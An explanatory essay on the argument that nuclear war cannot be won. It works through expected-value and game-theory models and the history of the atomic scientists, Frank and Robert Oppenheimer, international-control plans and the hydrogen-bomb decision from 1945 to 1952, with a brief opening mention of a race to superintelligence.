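# Why nuclear war cannot be won, and what the argument implies for a race to advanced AI

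## What it means to say a war cannot be won

"A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" is the best-known summary of an argument that scientists, strategists and heads of state have made since 1945. They argue that a nuclear war would leave every participant worse off than not fighting, so no prize could justify one. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the sentence in a joint statement at their Geneva summit in November 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985), and other leaders have repeated it since. Some writers now apply the same reasoning to a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

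The statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" makes two claims. The first is about outcomes, and the evidence that bears on it includes how many weapons would get through, what they would destroy, and how fast a country could recover. The second is about conduct. Neither follows from the other by logic alone. A pacifist thinks that nobody should fight even a winnable war, and a government may fight a war it expects to lose because it thinks surrender dishonourable. The National Interest's *Can a Nuclear War Be Won?*, an opinion article on Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin's 2021 restatement, accepts that American and NATO policy aims to prevent the use of nuclear weapons. But it rejects the claim that nobody could win, arguing that this overlooks what makes a threat of retaliation credible.

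What joins the halves is a view about what war is for. That view also settles which meaning of "won" matters most.

### Three meanings of "won"

"A nuclear war cannot be won" could mean that no country ends up better off than it would have been without the war, that no country ends up better off than its enemy, or that no country survives as a functioning society. Suppose two countries each start with 100 units of whatever they value, including lives and industry, and a nuclear war leaves one with 70 and the other with 20. The claim is then true in the first sense, because both countries have less than they would have had at peace. It is false in the second, because one country has 50 units more than its enemy. It may well be false in the third too, since the country with 70 could still have courts, harvests and a government.

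From here on, "winning" means ending a conflict better off than one would have been without it, and "relative advantage" means doing less badly than the enemy.

These meanings are easy to confuse. A planner who shows that the enemy would lose 80 units and their own side 30 has shown only a relative advantage. A planner who shows that the country could rebuild in twenty years has shown only survival. Neither has shown that the war can be won. If no society survives, nobody has gained, except perhaps a state that faced extinction anyway. But the argument against nuclear war does not depend on destruction that complete, so evidence that some people and factories would survive does not refute it.

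The choice of meaning also affects how many weapons a state thinks it needs. Arms Control Wonk's *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?* contrasts asking "how much is enough?" with calculating relative advantage and disadvantage, and predicts trouble for states that take up the calculations. A state that only wants to make war ruinous for an attacker can stop building once it has enough weapons to do that, but one that wants to come out ahead has no stopping point, because every new missile on the other side changes the balance.

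The case for putting the comparison with peace first goes back to Clausewitz, a Prussian general of the Napoleonic era, who called war "a real political instrument" in *On War*. Fighting is a means to a political aim, such as gaining a province. On that view, a government gains nothing by being less ruined than its enemy if its own losses outweigh the value of the province. Clausewitz concluded that once the effort required exceeds the value of the political aim, a state must give up that aim and make peace. His example was Frederick the Great, who never had the strength to overthrow Austria in the Seven Years' War. Frederick conserved his resources until the powers allied against him saw that the war was demanding far more of them than they had expected, and they made peace.

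Clausewitz's assumption that a government could watch its losses mount and then stop fits nuclear weapons badly. He described real war as lasting long enough for a guiding intelligence to steer it, rather than going off in a single discharge like a mine. An all-out nuclear exchange might do most of its damage within hours. If so, leaders have to weigh the expected losses against the object of the war before it starts or not at all.

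### When no chance of victory is high enough

Clausewitz wrote that a state able to fight on may still make peace because success is improbable or because it would cost too much. A modern formula has separate terms for these two considerations. If p is the chance of prevailing, V the value of the stake and C the cost of fighting, the expected value of war is pV − C, and a state should fight only if that exceeds the value of not fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) credits the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita with an influential formal version of this rule and finds looser versions throughout the literature. Fearon's own version sets the value of the stake at 1, so the expected value of war is p − c.

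Suppose the stake in a war is worth 10, fighting brings losses of 30, and not fighting is worth 0. Certain victory yields 10 − 30 = −20, and an even chance of victory yields 5 − 30 = −25. A second war over the same stake brings losses of only 2 but has a one in ten chance of success. It yields 1 − 2 = −1, so a government should stay out of this war too, but it is merely unlikely to be won. A better general or a new ally who raised the chance of success to one in two would change the result to 5 − 2 = +3. Neither could make the first war worth fighting, because even certain victory there yields −20.

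To say a war cannot be won therefore means that its harm would exceed everything victory would add to peace, whatever the odds of victory. This also makes sense of a less famous pledge in the 1985 statement, in which Reagan and Gorbachev promised not to seek military superiority, because superiority mostly improves those odds.

The other terms are open to dispute. V is whatever a leader thinks the stake is worth, so a government that puts it at 40 gets +10 from certain victory if C is 30. The claim that no prize could justify a nuclear war therefore means that C is larger than any V a government could sensibly have. The value of not fighting can also be far below zero. A state that expects to be conquered if it holds back may see even a terrible war as the smaller loss.

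C is the hardest of all to estimate, since no two states have ever used nuclear weapons against each other. It depends heavily on whether a war that began with a few of them would stay small, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) holds that no one knows. Suppose, for illustration, that a limited nuclear war means a loss of 2, an all-out one means a loss of 100, and victory over a stake of 10 is certain either way. The expected loss is smaller than the stake only if the chance of escalation is below about 8 percent, so a planner would have to be more than about 92 percent sure, without any precedent, that the war would stay limited.

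### The vocabulary of deterrence

Clausewitz discussed how a commander might make the enemy lose more in order to succeed. Deterrence applies this idea before any fighting starts. It means preventing an act by making the actor's expected losses from it exceed the expected gains.

An enemy may try to destroy the nuclear weapons that a state would use to punish an attack. A first strike is a nuclear attack that a state makes before the enemy has used its own nuclear weapons, usually in the hope of destroying them. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first strike. A country with 100 missiles, 60 of which would survive a surprise attack, therefore deters better than a country with 1,000, only 10 of which would survive. In *The strategy of conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) approached missile treaties by supposing that a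 government first decided how many missiles it would need to have left, after the enemy's opening attack on them, to punish the enemy adequately.

Strategists also distinguish between counterforce targeting, which aims at the enemy's weapons and command, and countervalue targeting, which aims at its cities and industry. A first strike is usually counterforce. Threats to retaliate have generally relied on countervalue targets, because many of the attacker's missiles would already have left their silos by the time of retaliation.

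Damage limitation means destroying enemy weapons, intercepting them or sheltering people to reduce the harm a state would suffer in a nuclear war. In the formula, it lowers C. If C fell from 30 to 8, certain victory over a stake of 10 would be worth +2, and the war would be winnable again. The claim that a nuclear war between well-armed states can be won therefore depends on either damage limitation working or the war staying limited.

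The rival, however, sees the same preparations as a threat, because a missile that could blunt an enemy attack by destroying weapons on the ground could also be used to start a war. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. In one of his examples, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy inevitably threatened any state with a coast, overseas trade or colonies.

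### Two games about restraint

The formula treats each state as deciding alone. In practice, the value of holding back depends on what the rival does. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, offers two simple models of this. In both, countries A and B each choose whether to disarm or arm without knowing the other's choice. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better.

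Here is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A arms | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B disarms, A gets 5 by arming and 4 by disarming. If B arms, A gets 3 by arming and nothing by disarming. A should therefore arm whatever B does. B has the same payoffs, so B should arm too. Each then gets 3, when both could have had 4 by disarming. This is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in which a prosecutor makes the same offer to two prisoners in separate cells. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

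Change one payoff, so that arming against a disarmed rival brings 3 instead of 5, and the result is an assurance game:

| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. The numbers are those the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for the hunters. If A expects B to disarm, A no longer gains by cheating and does best to disarm too. But if A expects B to arm, A does best to arm, and once both have armed, neither can do better by changing course alone. If q is the chance that B disarms, disarming is worth 4q to A on average and arming is worth 3 for certain, so A should disarm only if q is above three quarters. At even odds A should arm, although both sides would most prefer to disarm together.

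The same games apply when the choice is between attacking and holding back rather than between arming and disarming. A government that expects a successful surprise attack to leave it better off than peace is in something like a prisoner's dilemma. If it comes to believe that even a successful attack would leave it worse off, it is in something like an assurance game. The belief that nuclear war cannot be won therefore removes greed as a reason to attack but leaves fear, including the fear that the other side will strike first.

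Jervis lists reasons why a hunter who wants the stag might still go after the rabbit. His partner might not understand the situation, might lack self-control, or might distrust another member of the party, and voicing such a suspicion gives the others more reason to desert. Officials can also overlook the cooperative outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building after comparing what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but it omitted the possibility that neither would.

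Neither table is a forecast. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars have used them to explain. The objection has some merit, because governments move many times, watch each other and talk. Jervis pointed out that a prisoner's dilemma without a fixed end behaves much more like a stag hunt. Still, the games establish that two states can reach an outcome they both dislike even if neither is foolish or aggressive.

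### What belief in the argument leaves open

Talking ought to help, and Fearon showed why its frequent failure is puzzling. Two people can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off. But if both are sure they will win, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. Overconfidence can cause an ordinary war in this way.

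If the cost of fighting rises to $300 each, the same ratio as a cost of 30 for a stake of 10, two people who are both certain of victory now value the fight at minus $200. Overconfidence about winning is no longer enough to make them fight. But each would rather give up the entire $100 than fight, and knows the other would too, so each may stand firm and wait for the other to give way. Each has a reason to exaggerate their resolve, and Fearon finds that this incentive is one of the two main causes of war between rational states. The other is that a state may be unable to commit to a bargain it would later want to break.

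Fear can push two governments toward war even when neither is bargaining for anything. The Carnegie Endowment's book opens by quoting a passage that blames an arms build-up on "nightmares of inferiority" in both governments rather than hopes of gain. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether small initial chances of attack could multiply between two rational players as each allowed for what the other feared. War can also start by accident, and Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, complained that novelists had been more explicit about this in print than analysts had.

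None of these routes requires anyone to expect to gain from the war. The arithmetic therefore cannot settle what could still start a war that everyone believes cannot be won, and the cases from 1945 onward have to be examined with that question in mind.

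## Frank Oppenheimer and the atomic scientists, 1945–1949

Some of the people building the atomic bomb were among the first to warn that it would give its owner no lasting safety. In June 1945, a month before the first test, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, sent the War Department a memorandum on how the weapon would affect world politics. It became known as the Franck Report, after the group's chairman, the physicist James Franck. The group wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the new United Nations. It also wanted the United States to consult the UN about the bomb's use (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

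Secretary of War Henry Stimson's advisory committee asked four senior physicists, including Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, the narrower question of whether any demonstration could do as much to make Japan surrender as bombing its cities. The four replied that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". The Bulletin faults the committee for leaving out the lesson the Soviet Union would draw. That lesson had been the Chicago group's main worry, because they were thinking about the decade after the war.

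### Why a lead in bombs would not last

In March 1946 the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans had just founded, published *One World or None*, a short book for the public that made much the same case as Franck's group had. Robert Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe, Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein and others wrote chapters.

The atomic scientists first addressed secrecy. Physicists in many countries, including the Soviet Union, had understood the basic facts of nuclear fission by 1940. The United States could hide its engineering methods for a time, but not the principle, and after Hiroshima everyone also knew that a bomb would work.

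It followed that other states would build a bomb. Franck's group estimated that they would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. In *One World or None*, Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that a determined country would need about five years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty. The first Soviet test came on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the American one. Soviet spies had helped, so the date does not show how fast Soviet physicists could have worked alone. But it confirms the scientists' practical point that the United States could not count on keeping the bomb to itself.

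The third step in the argument was that no adequate defence existed. In a 1946 text that Air & Space Forces Magazine carries, the strategist Bernard Brodie observed that the bomb's makers had much less hope of inventing a defence than many laymen and military officers did. He quoted Robert Oppenheimer, who called atomic bombs weapons "of aggression, of surprise, and of terror" and thought that thousands might be used in the next war.

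Some arithmetic shows why they were so gloomy. An air force that lost nine out of every ten bombers on each raid would soon have to abandon an ordinary bombing campaign because it would run out of crews. But if 100 bombers carried one atomic bomb each, a defence that stopped 90 of them, which would have been a triumph in 1944, would still let ten through. K.C. Cole, a science writer who knew Robert's younger brother Frank well, cites a Japanese estimate that the Hiroshima bomb killed 140,000 people in the attack and the following months (*The Atomic Bomb, Exile and a Test of Brotherly Bonds*, Knowable Magazine, 2024). Ten such bombs on similar cities could kill 1.4 million people. To hold the attacker to a single hit, the defence would have to stop 99 bombers out of 100. Even that would not stop a bomb that agents had smuggled into a city in a crate, a threat that another chapter of *One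 World or None* discusses.

Franck's group then considered whether the United States, which had more factories and engineers than anyone else, could build so many bombs that fear of retaliation would stop anyone from attacking. They were describing deterrence before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb. They expected the arms race and saw that fear of retaliation might restrain it, but they did not trust that fear to keep the peace. They argued that a bigger industry would only give the country more and better bombs. If 50 bombs are enough to ruin a country's cities, a state that owns 1,000 is still in danger from a state that can deliver 50. And the weaker side, afraid of falling further behind, might be tempted to strike without warning, especially if it suspected that the Americans meant to attack.

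The four steps show that a country with a lead cannot make itself safe, but they don't show that a nuclear war cannot be won. Franck's group thought that no earlier weapon had favoured the aggressor so heavily. If so, a surprise attacker who destroyed the victim's bombs might well win. The argument that the attacker would also lose depends on the victim keeping a second-strike capability, and in 1945 hardly anyone had worked out whether it would.

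Paul Nitze, who was helping to prepare the official American survey of wartime bombing, also disputed the scientists' premises. After walking through the ruins of Hiroshima, he concluded that the atomic bomb was not the decisive weapon they claimed. History News Network quotes his view that it was "just going to be bigger than our present bombs". His view had some merit in the late 1940s, because the United States owned only about a dozen atomic bombs in mid-1947, too few to destroy a country as large as the Soviet Union. But Hiroshima was also evidence against him, because one aircraft had done damage there that took hundreds elsewhere, so the difference between atomic and conventional bombing would grow with every atomic bomb built.

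Groves raised an objection that was harder to answer. Early in 1946 he wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic bombs before that country became a threat. He could accept all four of the scientists' steps and still reach this conclusion, since a country whose lead cannot last has a reason to use it soon. The four steps concern a world in which both sides have the bomb, so the case against a preventive war in 1946 had to rest on other risks. The Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in reply, and American planners could not be sure of finding every laboratory and mine.

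### Frank Oppenheimer from Oak Ridge to the lecture hall

Frank Oppenheimer, eight years younger than Robert, was an experimental physicist. He described the war and its aftermath in *Frank Oppenheimer* (Weiner, 1973), an interview for the American Institute of Physics. At Berkeley he worked under Ernest Lawrence on the calutron, a machine for separating uranium-235, which splits easily, from the much more common uranium-238. The calutron sends electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two kinds land in different places and workers can collect them separately. The first beams Frank worked with carried a tenth of a microampere. By the time he had helped start up the production plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the figure was 100 amperes, a billion times as much.

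He recalled moving to Los Alamos only in May or June 1945, although Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Frank Oppenheimer* dates his arrival to 1943. He helped Kenneth Bainbridge prepare the Trinity test by letting off smoke bombs to study the wind, calculating whether the radioactive cloud would rise or spread out, and mapping ways to evacuate people across the desert. On 16 July he watched the explosion from five miles away, lying next to his brother. He told Weiner that he was most frightened by the glowing purple cloud, which looked for a while as if it might drift over them. Until he heard the news of Hiroshima, he told Cole, "I don't think I'd really thought of all those flattened people."

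Before the test, Frank Oppenheimer and most of the colleagues he talked to at Oak Ridge favoured dropping the bomb openly on an uninhabited place, so that ordinary Japanese people and the rest of the world would learn what it was. He most feared that the United States would keep the bomb hidden and hold it in reserve while bargaining with other countries. He and his brother Robert both hoped that a weapon so unlike any other would change how governments behaved, and they were disappointed when President Truman mentioned it to Stalin only in passing at the Potsdam conference.

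In late August 1945 Frank helped found the Association of Los Alamos Scientists, which campaigned for international control of atomic energy. He soon gave up weapons work, went back to Berkeley and started giving talks to audiences that included bankers, civic associations, schools, doctors, teachers and the officers' club at a naval base. He told them that people needed a new attitude to war, that the world needed controls on the bomb, and that the American military should not run atomic energy. *Guide to the Frank Oppenheimer Papers, 1902-1985* (Demeter and Laszcz, 2002) lists speeches from these years such as "Science and Peace" and "Public Welfare in the Atomic Age", as well as a 1948 essay, "Prevention of War".

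### The plan for international control

The scientists concluded that if no country could stay ahead or defend itself, the only lasting protection was an agreement that nobody would build the bomb. A promise alone would not be enough, since a state that kept its word might be at the mercy of one that had cheated. Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, gave the problem to a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Robert Oppenheimer was the board's leading scientist and supplied most of the technical reasoning in its report, which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

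The board reasoned that a plant making fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs, so inspectors who found one could not tell what it was for. They would have to judge the owner's intentions, and the plant's engineers would always know more about it than they did. The board therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, leaving individual countries only safer work, such as research with small quantities. Any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority's control would then be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

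The board also proposed that the Authority spread its plants around the world, so that if the agreement broke down, a government that seized the plants on its own soil would gain no monopoly. That government would still need perhaps a year to convert them to making bombs, which would give other countries time to respond. Robert was open about how much the plan required of governments. In a June 1946 article, quoted in Augusta Free Press' *Oppenheimer unleashed destruction beyond measure then tried to stop its further spread*, he wrote that it proposed that "in the field of atomic energy there be set up a world government".

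Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch put his own version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority but added swift and certain punishment for any state that broke the rules, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. He also specified that the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Acheson thought the punishment clause added nothing, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others would still have to decide whether to fight it, regardless of the voting rules.

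Five days later Andrei Gromyko offered the Soviet alternative, which reversed the order. All states would first sign a ban on making, holding or using atomic weapons, and would destroy existing bombs within three months of the ban taking effect. Inspection would come afterwards, and the veto would stay.

Soviet negotiators objected that the Authority would interfere deeply in their economy and send foreigners across their territory. Western governments held a majority in the United Nations, and without the veto the Soviet Union would have no protection against it. The timetable also seemed one-sided to the negotiators, since their country would have to disclose its uranium deposits and stop its research while the Americans kept both their bombs and the knowledge of how to make them. History News Network similarly describes the American government's position as international control that took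 an implicit American monopoly for granted.

The Americans had their own objections to Gromyko's ban. It would have required them to give up the only atomic bombs in existence in return for promises that nobody could verify, and a state caught cheating could have vetoed its own punishment.

Each government was asking the other to take the risk first. As in the assurance game, disarming made sense only if a country was confident its rival would disarm too, and neither Washington nor Moscow was. Their actions gave little reason for more trust. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the American navy set off two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll the month after the speech. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's approach on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could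 not take effect without Soviet consent, and the talks continued until 1948 without securing it.

Stalin would probably have rejected the plan even without Baruch's demand about the veto, which gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse. Acheson and Lilienthal's version, like Baruch's, would have put foreign managers in charge of Soviet uranium and left the bombs in American hands for the time being.

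### Experts or the public

The brothers shared a goal but disagreed about how to reach it. According to Cole, Robert believed that experts who understood the issues and had the power to act, including himself, should make the decisions about the bomb. Frank thought ordinary people had to take part, and that winning the peace would need everyone, just as winning the war had.

Robert's reason was that the scientists estimated the Soviet Union would have a bomb in perhaps four years, and he did not think anyone could educate the whole country by then. He expected officials to listen to him. Frank's reason came from Oak Ridge, where the project had trained thousands of people "fresh from farms and woods" to run some of the strangest equipment in the world. He had seen people become far more competent once they had real responsibility, and he expected the same of citizens who believed that their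 opinion counted.

In 1973, Frank told Weiner that the officials had not gone along with Robert after all. He conceded that his brother had been right that time was short, then said he was not so sure. Many younger scientists, who saw Robert as a hero, felt let down when he chose to work behind the scenes in Washington. Robert's defenders also tend to leave out a problem Frank saw in being an insider. To keep his influence, Robert had to get on with people who believed that the Soviet Union would march across Europe unless America armed at once, and after a while it was hard to separate his tactics from his beliefs.

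Frank's approach also had a gap, because American public pressure could not make the Soviet Union sign an agreement. Stalin did not answer to voters, and no American physicist could tour Soviet towns explaining the bomb. Even if Frank's talks had persuaded every bank manager and schoolteacher in the United States, the resulting pressure could at most have led to a more generous American offer.

Frank had little time to test his approach. In July 1947, as he was moving to a post at the University of Minnesota, the Washington Times-Herald reported that he had been a Communist. He had joined the party with his wife Jackie in 1937 and left it before the United States entered the war, but the article also made false allegations. He told the paper that the whole story was false and repeated this to the university in writing, which he later called stupid.

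In June 1949 the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned Frank Oppenheimer. He testified that he had been a Communist Party member and refused to talk about anyone else. The committee also questioned his brother Robert, who answered, "I ask you not to press these questions about my brother" (Shapin, *Uncle of the Bomb*, a review of Cole's biography of Frank). The university had already approved Frank for a tenured post, but it now forced him out, saying he had lied in 1947. Physics departments in Seattle and Chicago and at Cornell wanted to hire him, but each offer fell through, and FBI agents made it plain that he would have to give them names if he wanted a university job. He spent most of the next decade raising cattle in Colorado. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in the summer he lost his post.

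### What Frank said about winning a nuclear war

Neither Frank's interview with Weiner nor Cole's essay contains a statement by him that a nuclear war cannot be won. He may have made one elsewhere. Demeter and Laszcz list several likely places, including "The Mathematics of Destruction" (Saturday Review, 1965) and "A War in the Shadow of the H-Bomb" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1968), but the titles don't show what he argued. Attributing the thesis to him is therefore imprecise. He belonged to a movement whose reasoning led towards it, and he spent years explaining that reasoning to the public. Nothing connects him with the wording of the sentence that Reagan and Gorbachev adopted in November 1985; he had died that February.

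The closest he came was a remark to Weiner about why the talks of the 1940s had failed. He said, in effect, that people believe they should fight for something if it matters enough to them, and he did not blame them, because history, literature and moral teaching had all told them so. Then the scientists told them that fighting could no longer serve any cause. In Clausewitz's terms, that is close to the thesis, because it means war can no longer be a means to a political end. But Frank was describing what the scientists as a group had told people a quarter of a century earlier, and he brought it up to explain why it had not been enough.

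He thought this happened because audiences took in only half of the message. The talks made them very afraid of an atomic attack, but they did not absorb what the scientists said about nationalism or about other ways to settle conflicts between countries. He came to think that relying on fear had been a mistake. Fear alone was compatible with an arms race, because someone who is terrified of atomic attack and knows of no other way to protect what they care about may well want their government to have more bombs.

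## The hydrogen bomb and Robert Oppenheimer's warning, 1949–1953

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 confirmed the atomic scientists' forecast that the American lead would not last. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, physicists who had worked on the wartime bomb, urged the government to open a new lead by building a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb, which gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, to fuse light nuclei, chiefly those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

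The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that now ran the American nuclear weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Robert Oppenheimer chaired this group, the General Advisory Committee. Eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none endorsed the effort.

### What the advisers recommended

The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a determined effort to build the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years, although nobody yet knew how to ignite deuterium and only a full test could show whether a design worked. The members were troubled that the bomb's explosive power would have no natural limit. Deuterium is cheap, so engineers could keep adding it until the bomb was too heavy to carry. The committee could think of no military target that needed such an explosion,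 and concluded that using the bomb would take "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further.

Six members, including Oppenheimer, signed a majority statement that the United States should never build the weapon, whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage, that a few such bombs might spread radioactivity around the globe, and that owning one would turn world opinion against the United States. They doubted that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within ten years, and thought an American programme would not deter it from trying. If the Soviet Union built and used one, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. *Oppenheimer's Bypassed Solution to the Nuclear Danger* (Goldfischer, 2024) credits Oppenheimer with writing the statement, but Oppenheimer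 later testified that James Conant, the president of Harvard, had written it.

Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate statement. They condemned the weapon in stronger language than the majority used, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a weaker commitment, because American restraint would depend on the Soviet reply. They wanted the president to announce that building the weapon was wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge not to do so. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because existing instruments would very probably detect a test. They added that American atomic bombs were an adequate means of retaliation for the "production or use" of a Super, which, read literally, means threatening a country with atomic attack for building one.

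Both groups objected mainly to what the winner of a war with hydrogen bombs would have done, and neither wrote that such a war would have no winner. *Political Authority or Atomic Celebrity* (Borghi, 2019) quotes a letter from September 1945 in which the physicist Arthur Compton had put the objection more bluntly. He, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence would "prefer defeat in war to victory" if winning meant such a disaster. Compton assumed that victory was possible. The majority came closer to the later argument that nuclear war cannot be won when they wrote that atomic bombs would serve as well for retaliation, which implies that a second, larger kind of bomb would add little to an already terrible threat.

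### What "a thousand times more powerful" means

The Commission had asked about a bomb that would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb and therefore destroy 20 to 100 times the area.

An explosion spreads its energy through a roughly spherical volume of air, which grows with the cube of its radius. Doubling the distance at which the blast has a given strength therefore takes eight times the energy. The radius of destruction grows as Y^(1/3), where Y is the yield, or energy released. The destroyed area grows as the square of the radius, or Y^(2/3).

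| Yield | Energy | Radius | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kilotons (Hiroshima) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 megatons | 100 | 4.6 | 22 |
| 15 megatons | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is the energy of a million tons. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed a little under five square miles. A 15-megaton bomb would destroy nearly 500 square miles, more than the land area of New York City.

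Because the area destroyed matters more than the energy released to someone planning an attack, strategists measure arsenals in equivalent megatonnage, which is the number of weapons multiplied by Y^(2/3), where Y is the yield of each weapon in megatons. One 15-megaton bomb has an equivalent megatonnage of about 6. A thousand 15-kiloton bombs release the same total energy but have an equivalent megatonnage of about 61, so dividing the energy among small bombs destroys ten times the area. But the attacker then has to deliver a thousand bombs. If a defence stopped 90 out of 100 bombers, the remaining ten, each carrying a 15-megaton bomb, could devastate as much ground as a thousand bombers carrying Hiroshima bombs. The Super appealed to the military because each bomber that got through could destroy far more ground.

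Equivalent megatonnage measures only blast, and it can overstate or understate the damage a bomb does. If a bomb flattens 500 square miles but the city covers only 20, most of the blast hits the surrounding countryside. But heat from a large bomb can start fires well beyond the worst of the blast. The General Advisory Committee pointed out that radioactivity also grows roughly in proportion to energy. A thousandfold increase in yield can therefore produce something like a thousand times the fallout, even though the blast area grows only a hundredfold.

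### Truman's decision

The Atomic Energy Commission accepted its advisers' recommendation by three votes to two. President Truman then asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to review it. Johnson supported the hydrogen bomb programme and Lilienthal opposed it, which left Acheson to decide.

George Kennan, a diplomat who directed planning at the State Department, wrote a paper to persuade Acheson that a small number of atomic weapons was enough to deter the Soviet Union, and that any more would be redundant or bring "diminishing returns". Acheson rejected it. According to Borghi, Acheson later recalled that the American people would not have tolerated delaying nuclear research. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. The same day, he ordered a review of American strategy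 in light of a possible Soviet hydrogen bomb. The review became the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950).

A better reason for building the hydrogen bomb than public opinion was that Soviet scientists might try to build one regardless of what the United States did. If they failed, an American bomb would be an advantage, and if they succeeded, it would keep the United States from facing a Soviet one without its own. Building was the better choice in either case, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The majority replied that this argument got the payoffs wrong, because a country that could already ruin its attacker would lose nothing important by going without a hydrogen bomb.

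The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and dropped a true hydrogen bomb from an aircraft in November 1955, so the committee's majority had been too hopeful about the decade. But they were right that an American programme would not stop the Soviet one. It is harder to say whether the United States would have been in danger in 1955 without its own hydrogen bomb, because that depends on how many of its atomic bombers would have survived a surprise attack and reached their targets. The committee did not try to estimate this.

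### The Panel of Consultants and the test that might have waited

Opponents of the hydrogen bomb had one more chance, because an untested weapon is hard to rely on. In April 1952 Acheson appointed a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer. Its other members included Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, and Allen Dulles of the Central Intelligence Agency.

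The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record Dulles asking on 6 May whether arms races had ever ended in anything but war. Bush replied that the atomic bomb had changed the situation. He said that no aggressor had ever started a war knowing that he would "get licked", and that everybody could now see there was little chance of victory in a modern war without overwhelming material destruction. Bush thought this might make a disarmament agreement easier to reach. His argument is close to the claim that a nuclear war cannot be won, and he used it to ask what two governments might agree on if they both believed it.

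As an example, he said at the end of the meeting that the United States could promise not to test a hydrogen bomb as long as the Soviet Union made the same promise. The panel developed this into a proposal to postpone the American test planned for that November. Each side could watch from outside the other's borders for a multi-megaton explosion, so the agreement would not need the inspections that had helped to defeat the plans for international control. Cheating would also bring only a limited advantage at first, because the American device weighed about 80 tons and officials expected a successful test to lead to usable weapons only after some 18 months. If the Soviet Union tested first, American scientists could use the preparations they had already made to follow with their own test.

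In the assurance game, the proposal reduced the harm from misplaced trust, because a government that was cheated could catch up. With the earlier payoffs, a government should hold back only if it is more than 75 percent sure that its rival will too. If the payoff for being cheated rises from 0 to 2, the threshold falls to 50 percent.

The panel also argued that the United States had more to lose than the Soviet Union from a world with hydrogen bombs, because it and its allies had more big cities that were suitable targets. A successful American test would prove to Soviet scientists that a hydrogen bomb could work, and its debris might give them clues to the design.

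At the May meeting, John Ferguson of the State Department objected that a ban without inspection would undermine the American position that all disarmament had to start with disclosure and verification. Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan, thought the Soviet Union would use the pause to catch up and then break the agreement. He also doubted that outside monitoring would always be enough. Nitze's scenario was plausible, but the American lead in atomic bombs made 1952 a good time to take the risk, which would only grow as that lead shrank.

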